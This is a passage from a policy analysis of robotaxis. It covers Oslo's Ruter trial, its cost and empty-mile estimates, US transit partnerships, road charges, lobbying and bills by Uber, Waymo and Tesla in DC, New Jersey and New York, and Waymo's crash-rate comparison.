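Ruter has since ordered six of MOIA's vans. It first promised them for summer 2026 (Ruter, 2025), but its web page *Autonomous transport on-demand* (2025, later updated) gives September as the opening date for passengers. A safety operator still sits in the driver's seat, and Ruter hasn't decided what to charge.

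The trial excludes many of the disabled people whom the service is eventually supposed to help. Because the vans are still prototypes, European rules require passengers to be at least 15 years old and 135 centimetres tall, and able to get in and out without help. People with pacemakers or certain other medical conditions can't ride either. MOIA says it hopes to get EU approval for the production model in 2027.

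If the trial goes well, Ruter wants many more vehicles. Ruter's *The economics of a shared autonomous on-demand service* (2025) estimates that 500 shared cars would cost €560 million over 10 years. That is an average of 92 cents per passenger-kilometre, with the figure falling to 63 cents in the tenth year. With 3,000 cars, the average would be 51 cents.

Ruter would charge about €1 per kilometre at first. It compares this with 20 cents for public transport, 70 cents for a private car and €3.20 for ride-hailing alone. The authority wants the service to run without a subsidy, since it couldn't otherwise afford to expand it across the region.

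The estimate depends heavily on people sharing cars. Ruter assumes an average of 1.9 passengers in an occupied car, but the trial had about 1.2 per trip. With 1.2 passengers, the average cost rises from 92 cents to about €1.46 per passenger-kilometre, and the tenth-year cost from 63 cents to €1. A private car would then remain cheaper. Sharing should get easier with more cars and passengers, because more people will be going the same way at the same time, but some may not want to share. A student who interviewed passengers for Ruter's project found that women worried more than men about sharing a car with strangers when there was no driver.

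Ruter also expects its cars to carry passengers 73% of the time and to stand still for half of the remaining time. If they drive at the same speed when empty, they would drive about 16% of their kilometres without passengers, a third of Waymo's latest share in California.

Empty driving affects traffic as well as cost. Ruter calculates that 10,000 shared cars could replace a fifth of private car travel in the region and remove 514 million kilometres of driving a year. Its assumptions imply that the private cars would have driven about 1.66 billion kilometres. If the shared cars drove 48% of their distance empty, as Waymo's do, they would drive 1.86 billion kilometres, increasing traffic by about 200 million. Even with 1.9 people in each occupied car, the plan would reduce traffic only if the cars drove less than about 42% of their distance empty.

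The consultancy COWI got more optimistic results in an earlier study for Ruter. It simulated the Oslo region with shared driverless vehicles in place of private cars, taxis and infrequent buses, and found that traffic would fall by 14 to 31%. Ruter estimates that this would take 20,000 to 30,000 vehicles. It also warns that private driverless cars could make congestion severely worse if nobody restricts them.

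The main obstacle to going from six vans to 30,000 is money. Ruter estimates that reaching 500 vehicles would take 2 to 2.8 billion kroner of investment. At the same price per vehicle, 30,000 would cost at least 120 billion kroner, though mass production should make them cheaper. UITP points out that public authorities can't raise venture capital as robotaxi companies do, and that grants usually pay for short trials. The service often ends when the grant runs out.

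UITP proposes that authorities order vehicles together, because it thinks manufacturers need demand for several tens of thousands before public transport vehicles make business sense for them. The EU also limits approvals to 1,500 driverless vehicles a year per manufacturer, so a single supplier would need 20 years to deliver Oslo's 30,000.

### American agencies and robotaxi companies

American agencies have more robotaxis nearby, so some are trying to use these existing services. In September 2025, Waymo and Via, a company that runs on-demand transport for cities, announced that Waymo's cars would join the public transport service in Chandler, Arizona. This lets the city offer driverless rides without buying vehicles, and Waymo gets passengers whose fares the public subsidises.

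Waymo has also started a reward scheme in the San Francisco Bay Area (Waymo, *Introducing transit rewards*, 2026). Riders who combine a Waymo with public transport, and pay for both with a linked Visa card, get credit towards future Waymo rides. California's transport secretary welcomed the idea. The credit is $2.85 (Dow, *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back*, 2026), or about 14% of a $20 fare.

In *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026), public transport campaigners say the scheme could help regional rail but can't replace a good bus service. This seems right, because the authority benefits if someone who used to drive all the way now takes the train and a Waymo, but someone who used to take a bus to the station gets the same reward, and the bus loses a passenger. Waymo can also end the offer after people have changed their habits.

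Other agencies would rather run their own shuttles. Jacksonville, Florida, opened a service in 2025 with 14 self-driving vans, each with an attendant, on a route of about 3.5 miles. The project cost about $65 million. In Atlanta, researchers are studying driverless vehicles for on-demand trips to and from stations, following a trial with human drivers called MARTA Reach. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) notes that agencies don't let drivers use the dispatch app while the vehicle is moving, to avoid distracting them. A driver learns about a new passenger only at the next stop, perhaps after passing the right turning. Software can reroute a driverless shuttle immediately, so it might carry more people even if it costs the same.

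### Charges for driving and for driving empty

An authority can influence how companies use their robotaxis by charging them for using the road, even if it has no robotaxis of its own. The effect depends heavily on what it charges for, as this example of an 8-mile ride with two operators shows.

| Charge | Operator with 30% empty miles | Operator with 50% empty miles |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per ride | $1.00 | $1.00 |
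| 10 cents for every mile driven | $1.14 | $1.60 |
| 25 cents for every empty mile | $0.86 | $2.00 |

A charge per ride raises money but gives neither operator a reason to drive fewer empty miles. A charge per empty mile gives the strongest incentive to do so and would also make parking more attractive than circling. At 50 cents a mile, the robotaxi that circles at 10 miles an hour would cost its owner $8 an hour instead of $3.

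Such a charge can also discourage trips that the authority wants. A car sent to a distant suburb has to drive further to the pickup and probably comes back empty. The authority could charge only in busy areas at busy times, when an extra car delays the most people. Charging every vehicle there would be fairer, since a private driverless car that goes home empty to avoid parking takes up as much road as a robotaxi. But a charge on robotaxis alone is much easier to introduce, because many voters drive and would have to pay a charge that covered every vehicle.

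Prices alone may not be enough. *Transport Policy Optimization with Autonomous Vehicles* (Bösch, Ciari and Axhausen, 2018) compared public transport subsidies, charges on car travel and different ways of organising driverless services, including one operator or several, with and without shared rides. All the measures worked in the expected direction, but only the way the services were organised had a statistically significant effect. Higher road charges might have had a clearer effect, but the result supports Ruter's view that competing fleets won't reduce traffic and that the region should have one integrated fleet.

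A single fleet would need strict terms because its operator would have a monopoly. The operator could keep most of the money saved on drivers, and passengers would have no alternative if the service got worse.

### Contracts and data

UITP wants authorities to use licences as well as charges. A licence could require a robotaxi company to connect to stations, serve quiet areas and off-peak hours, keep its fares within a set range and carry a minimum number of people per vehicle. The last condition would be hard for today's companies to meet. Waymo averages 1.4 passengers, well below the 1.9 that a city would require if it adopted Ruter's assumption.

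UITP has its own interest in licences that force robotaxis to support public transport. Its more than 2,000 members include the operators that would lose passengers to robotaxis, and such licences also protect those operators from competition. UITP does accept that driverless services can replace traditional ones where they work better. Eurocities, a network of large cities, now expects robotaxis to come, so its policy paper *Making Automated Mobility work for cities and people in Europe* similarly discusses how automation can serve public goals.

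An authority can also pay for the rides it wants. Suppose a suburban bus costs $182 an hour, the American average, and carries six people an hour. Robotaxis could take the same six people 3.7 miles each for about $52. The authority could use the savings to serve another suburb or run the service all evening.

But the contract has to limit how many rides the authority pays for. An extra passenger on a half-empty bus costs the authority nothing, while an extra robotaxi ride costs it $8.60, or $6.60 if the passenger pays $2. Many more people may use the robotaxis because a door-to-door car is much more convenient than an hourly bus. At about 27 rides an hour, the authority would be spending as much as it did on the bus.

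In 2017 the Canadian town of Innisfil began to subsidise Uber rides with human drivers instead of starting a bus service. The rides became so popular that their cost far exceeded the original budget, so in 2019 the town raised fares and limited the number of subsidised trips per person.

Authorities need data to use any of these tools. Without it, they can't charge for empty miles or check that a company serves poor districts as well as rich ones. California publishes monthly totals, but Abdelhalim notes that companies heavily redact their reports, claiming confidentiality. The public figures show how many miles Waymo drove empty in the state, but not whether any of those miles were near busy bus stops at rush hour.

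A contract can require companies to share more data. The authority would need to know where and when cars drive empty, how long people wait in each district and how often wheelchair users can't get a ride. It doesn't need passengers' names, and it can ask for totals by street and hour to make individual trips harder to trace. Companies may still object that competitors could learn where demand is highest. Partly for this reason, Ruter wants travel data to stay under public control. That is easier for an authority that runs the app and signs the contract than for one that has to ask a company whose cars are already on its streets.

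## How have these interests shaped the laws?

Robotaxi companies have mostly asked lawmakers for rules that suit their business models, but they got few of them in 2026. Waymo and Tesla want permission to run services without human drivers, preferably under one national law. Uber needs other companies to offer their robotaxis through its app, so it has lobbied for laws that would require hybrid networks.

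| Company | Income from robotaxis | Rules that would help it | Rules that would hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Fares, mostly through its own app | Permits for driverless services, one national law | A minimum share of human drivers |
| Tesla | Fares, and sales of a car with no steering wheel | The same, and new federal design standards | Compulsory lidar or radar |
| Uber | A share of fares in its partners' cars | Compulsory hybrid networks | Permits for rival apps without drivers |

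In the United States, the federal government oversees vehicle safety standards, states license drivers and local governments regulate the use of roads, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. In a robotaxi the driver is part of the vehicle, so all three can claim some authority over it. Bills on autonomous vehicles have failed in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington State and Illinois.

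### What Washington, DC, wanted to charge

Companies can test AVs in Washington, DC, only with an operator on board. In May 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the city council's transport committee, introduced a bill to let them carry paying passengers without one. The Council of the District of Columbia's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* would have required each company to:

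- insure every car for at least $5 million
- pay $1 million to apply and another $5 million for a three-year permit
- pay 15 cents for every mile its cars drove, with or without a passenger
- run no more than 200 cars until the city approved a plan for more
- wait until January 2028 to start a ride-hailing service.

Spread over 200 cars and three years, the $6 million comes to $10,000 per car per year. For the busy robotaxi in the earlier example, which drives 300 miles a day, that adds about $1.20 to an 8-mile ride. The mileage charge, which also applies to empty miles, adds another $2. Together they would use up most of the $3.70 by which that robotaxi undercuts a human driver.

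The Innovation Majority, a think tank that favours AVs, calculated charges of $1.65 on a 5-mile, $15 ride. Of this, 90 cents is the city's 6% tax on ride-hailing, which Uber and Lyft already pay. The other 75 cents is the mileage charge, calculated only on the miles with a passenger. If 40% of the miles are empty, the mileage charge is $1.25 and the total $2.15.

Waymo supported the bill anyway, and eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) reports that the company was already developing two service centres in the city. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that AV companies objected to the mileage charge, the fleet limit and the wait until 2028 at a hearing in July. Business and community groups proposed a charge per trip instead of per mile. That would suit Waymo, whose cars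 in California drive nearly half their miles empty, but it would remove the bill's main incentive to reduce those miles.

Unions and drivers opposed the bill over safety concerns and because the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers could lose work. Allen tried to win them over with a revised version in November. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) compares the two versions.

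| | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per car |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Fleet limit | 200 cars per company, which the city could raise | 200 per company and 800 in the city, unless the council passed a new law |
| Ride-hailing drivers' right to bargain collectively | No | Yes |
| Wheelchair-accessible cars | No quota | 20% of each fleet by 2034 |

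The new charges would have added only about $1 to the same 8-mile ride. If each robotaxi replaces four drivers, as Uber estimates, 800 cars would do the work of 3,200 people, or about 9% of the city's gig workers.

Allen's own committee voted the bill down on 12 November, two days after he presented the compromise version (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Janeese Lewis George, a council member and then the presumptive next mayor, had already called it "irresponsible" to rush the bill when AI might put many people out of work (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). However, Rogers expected paid rides to start in 2028 at the earliest.

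### Humans for 85% of rides in New Jersey

New Jersey has been considering a three-year pilot programme for driverless vehicles. Companies would need state approval and at least $5 million of insurance, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla seeks customer backing to oppose New Jersey driverless vehicle bills*. In July 2026 Wired reported that an Uber lobbyist had circulated an additional clause that would, for three years, require human drivers to complete 85% of the rides on any platform that offered driverless ones.

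Under the clause, a platform would need about 635 human-driven rides a week for each robotaxi that provided 112 rides a week. Waymo's app has no human drivers, so Waymo would have to recruit thousands of them or put its cars on another company's app. A platform that already provided 850,000 human-driven rides a week could add 150,000 robotaxi rides, enough for about 1,300 cars.

The clause wasn't in the bill when eWeek described it in mid-July, and the bill was still pending. Waymo had objected to what was apparently an earlier version, which required a driver in every car during the pilot. Its representative testified that the requirement would put New Jersey "out of scope for Waymo in the next three years", according to Andrew Zwicker's *Hillsborough Lawmaker Introduces Bill to Establish Self-Driving Vehicle Pilot Program*. New Jersey 101.5 reported that Waymo could start within months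 without that requirement.

Tesla has a different complaint. The bill would require cameras and two other types of sensor, and Tesla's robotaxis have only cameras. Tesla's *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* calls this "anti-competitive favoritism". Zwicker, the physicist and state senator who sponsored the bill, told The Verge that he was "pro-New Jersey safety" rather than against Tesla, according to Electrek.

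Whatever Zwicker's reasons, the sensor rule would help Waymo against Tesla. A rule about how often the cars crash would be fairer, because Tesla could then show that cameras are enough, if they are. Washington's bill took this approach by letting the city refuse a permit if a company's cars were more dangerous than "a human driver of average competence".

### Uber's arguments for hybrid networks

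Javi Correoso, who leads Uber's US policy team, told the council in Washington that riders should always be able to choose a human driver. Uber argues that a market with only robotaxis would put drivers out of work and give Waymo a monopoly. It also says people are still needed when demand surges, when a car can't finish a trip and outside the robotaxis' service areas. According to Ride AI, Correoso also pointed out that some older and disabled riders need physical help, which a robotaxi can't give.

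Critics see the rule as a way to force Uber's rivals to operate through Uber's app. In The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*, Greg Rogers of The Innovation Majority calls the rule an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competition. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Waymo considers the rule unnecessary because it already operates in several cities alongside apps that use human drivers.

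Uber is right about reliability, but reliability doesn't require a shared app. Someone who can't get a Waymo can open Uber instead, as long as enough drivers are still working. In the New York simulation described earlier, drivers left faster than AVs arrived, so a city has some reason to worry about having too few drivers. It could limit how quickly AV fleets grow without deciding whose app the cars use.

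The risk of a monopoly is more serious, since Waymo has far more robotaxis than its American competitors. But few companies besides Uber and Lyft have enough drivers to meet an 85% rule, so the law could replace one dominant company with another. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, recommends letting any qualified company enter the market, banning contracts that lock companies in, and giving riders access to competing networks in one place. Riders could then compare a Waymo with a human driver without Uber controlling the comparison. Uber and Waymo might both dislike the ban on lock-in contracts, because their agreement in Austin and Atlanta has kept other developers' robotaxis off Uber there.

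Uber has reversed its position. In its early years the company ignored or fought local taxi rules, and it repeatedly challenged laws in Seattle that would have let drivers bargain collectively, according to Novara Media's *Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers’ Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here*. Macdonald, Uber's president, wrote in May 2026 that those conflicts had damaged trust for years and that "that experience changed us", Axios reported. Uber's commercial position has also changed, since it is no longer the newcomer that taxi rules held back and would now benefit from rules that hold back new competitors.

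### Fifteen million dollars in New York

Uber and Waymo spent about $15 million on lobbying in New York State in the first half of 2026, according to Jefferson (2026) in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*. Most of that spending had little to do with robotaxis.

| Reported lobbying, January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group backed by Uber | $12.7 million |
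| Uber, without the $9.1 million it passed to that group | $1.2 million |
| Waymo | $1.1 million |

Citizens for Affordable Rates campaigned for changes to car insurance law and spent nearly all its money on advertising and marketing. Its political committee spent almost $12 million more to support the primary campaign of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who had proposed the changes. The state's trial lawyers, who opposed her on insurance, spent $715,000 on lobbying.

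Uber got most of what it wanted. New York's legislature narrowed the definition of a serious injury, so fewer people can sue for pain and suffering. Drivers who are more than half at fault for a crash can no longer recover damages. Governor Hochul dropped a third proposal, which would have changed how several defendants share liability.

In January Hochul also proposed limited testing of driverless ride-hailing outside New York City (Galindo, 2026), but she abandoned the plan early in the session, so Waymo got nothing.

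Uber's side outspent Waymo by more than 12 to 1, and a local watchdog group blames the result on money. The spending probably mattered, but the proposals also differed in their appeal to voters. Nearly every car owner would like cheaper insurance, while robotaxis threaten some people's work and most New Yorkers have never ridden in one.

Cheaper insurance also helps human drivers compete with robotaxis. If premiums in the earlier example fell by half, a human-driven ride would cost $1 less to provide and a ride in the busy robotaxi about 50 cents less, so the robotaxi's advantage would shrink from $3.70 to about $3.20. In *Uber License to Kill* (2026), Consumer Watchdog links Uber's campaigns on liability in several states to its robotaxi plans, and accuses the company of trying to avoid legal accountability while it expands them. That link is possible, but Uber has a simpler motive because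 it pays for insurance on millions of human-driven rides every day.

### What drivers' unions want

Unions have had more success than either company at stopping robotaxi bills. Bill Davis, president of Teamsters Local 639, opposed the one in Washington because he thought it would come "at the expense of middle-class professional drivers". In New York, the ride-hailing driver Michele Dottin told Galindo that "even one autonomous vehicle" would hurt drivers.

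Unions agree with Uber that cities should introduce robotaxis slowly and keep human drivers. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told the Financial Times that Uber and the unions had sometimes been on the same side, and that their pressure had helped delay robotaxis. Sellers writes that Pastreich isn't relying on Uber's support to last, and quotes a former Uber executive from the same Financial Times report as saying, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose."

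Pastreich has good reason to be careful. A rule that reserves 85% of rides for human drivers would not protect what they earn from those rides, and it would expire after three years, about when Uber hopes to have many more robotaxis. Unions also want protections that would cost Uber money, such as collective bargaining.

In Atlanta, where Waymo's cars are available on Uber's app, a drivers' union wants limits on the number of robotaxis and more public data, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Its members share screenshots of falling earnings, but the union has no overall figures and accepts that fuel and insurance costs could be part of the reason. Some of its demands would need state action, and Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles.

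### One law for the whole country

Waymo and Tesla asked for national rules at a Senate hearing in February 2026. A company that wants to serve dozens of cities would save a lot of time if it didn't have to win over each state. National rules could also override state laws (known as preemption). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee, argued that national standards would reduce conflicting requirements. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, supports a law on driverless cars but questioned whether states would keep enough power to respond to safety problems.

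One House bill, H.R. 4661, would allow more driverless cars and overrule state laws that require a driver in commercial vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026). The bill might not overrule Uber's clause in New Jersey, because that clause sets a quota for the platform and doesn't require a person in each car.

In January Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, published a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. It would be the first federal law specifically about AV safety and would require a new kind of federal safety standard, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The two had hoped to attach their rules to a large transport funding bill, which Congress is much more likely to pass than a separate law on robotaxis.

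Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier and close to what Uber spent, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). The Trump administration is rewriting safety standards for cars without steering wheels or pedals, which doesn't require a vote in Congress and would help Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox.

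| Proposal | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Driverless permits in Washington, DC | Rejected in committee on 12 November 2026 |
| New Jersey's pilot programme | Still pending in July 2026 |
| Uber's 85% clause | Not in New Jersey's bill in July 2026 |
| Robotaxi testing in New York State | Abandoned by the governor early in the 2026 session |
| New York's insurance changes | Two of three passed |
| H.R. 4661 and the SELF DRIVE Act | Not passed by July 2026 |

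### Support from people who don't sell rides

Most of the companies' positions are predictable from how they make money, but commercial interest doesn't explain all the support for robotaxis. The Coalition for Smarter Growth's *Support for the B26-0684* (2026) backed Washington's bill, although the group campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport. Zwicker sponsored New Jersey's bill after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. In Congress, Russ Fulcher, a Republican from Idaho, has argued that the United States must compete with China in car technology, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025).

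Some doctors call driverless cars a public health imperative. If robotaxis prevent many deaths and injuries, a city could have good reason to allow them even if all the profit went to Alphabet.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares

Waymo's study with Swiss Re counted insurance claims. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates with human benchmarks in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The study covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

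The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to the federal safety regulator. For human drivers, they used police records from the same areas and added an estimate of unreported injury crashes. They left out freeways and adjusted for Waymo driving more on some streets than others. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

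Waymo's own staff did the work, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of method alone. The figure for serious injuries is less certain than the others because it is based on very few crashes. Deaths are even rarer, and there are too few for a reliable comparison. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the 270 million miles Waymo has now covered.

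The study also ended before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so it doesn't cover the construction zones that led California to bar Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. A crash rate also leaves out some things that worry cities. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, and federal officials have told AV companies to stop getting in the way of emergency crews.

The average driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. A sober ride-hailing driver in a fairly new car is probably safer than average, so replacing that driver prevents fewer crashes than the study suggests.

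Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit. If a Waymo drives 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger, an 85% lower rate of serious crashes per mile means about 71% fewer serious crashes per passenger mile for someone who used to drive their own car. That is still a large improvement, but someone who used to take the bus may gain nothing, since buses are already very safe.

### Where safety and profit lead to different rules

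A good safety record is a strong argument against Uber's 85% clause. If all of a city's ride-hailing trips moved to cars that crash 85% less often, serious crashes on those trips would fall by 85%, compared with about 13% if robotaxis were limited to 15% of trips. The actual difference would be smaller, because Waymo couldn't replace every driver within three years.

The same record is limited evidence about other companies' cars. Tesla's campaign in New Jersey cites the 578 people who died on the state's roads in a year and attributes over 94% of serious crashes to human error. But Tesla's software wouldn't necessarily have avoided the crashes that people caused. Waymo's results come from cars with lidar and radar, and each developer needs evidence from its own cars. A law requiring that evidence would suit Waymo, which already has it, and delay companies with few driverless miles.

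Profit and safety are most likely to conflict over liability. A company earns more if injured people can claim less, but it then has less reason to prevent injuries. Washington's bill would have made the robotaxi company the legal driver and stopped it from forcing passengers into private arbitration. If Waymo really causes 92% fewer injury claims, as the Swiss Re study found, such rules should burden it less than they would burden its competitors.

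A national law could also suit the companies better than the public. California used its power to bar Waymo from freeways. If Congress took that power away, Waymo's business would be interrupted less often, but passengers and road workers would depend on the federal regulator to act as quickly as the state did.
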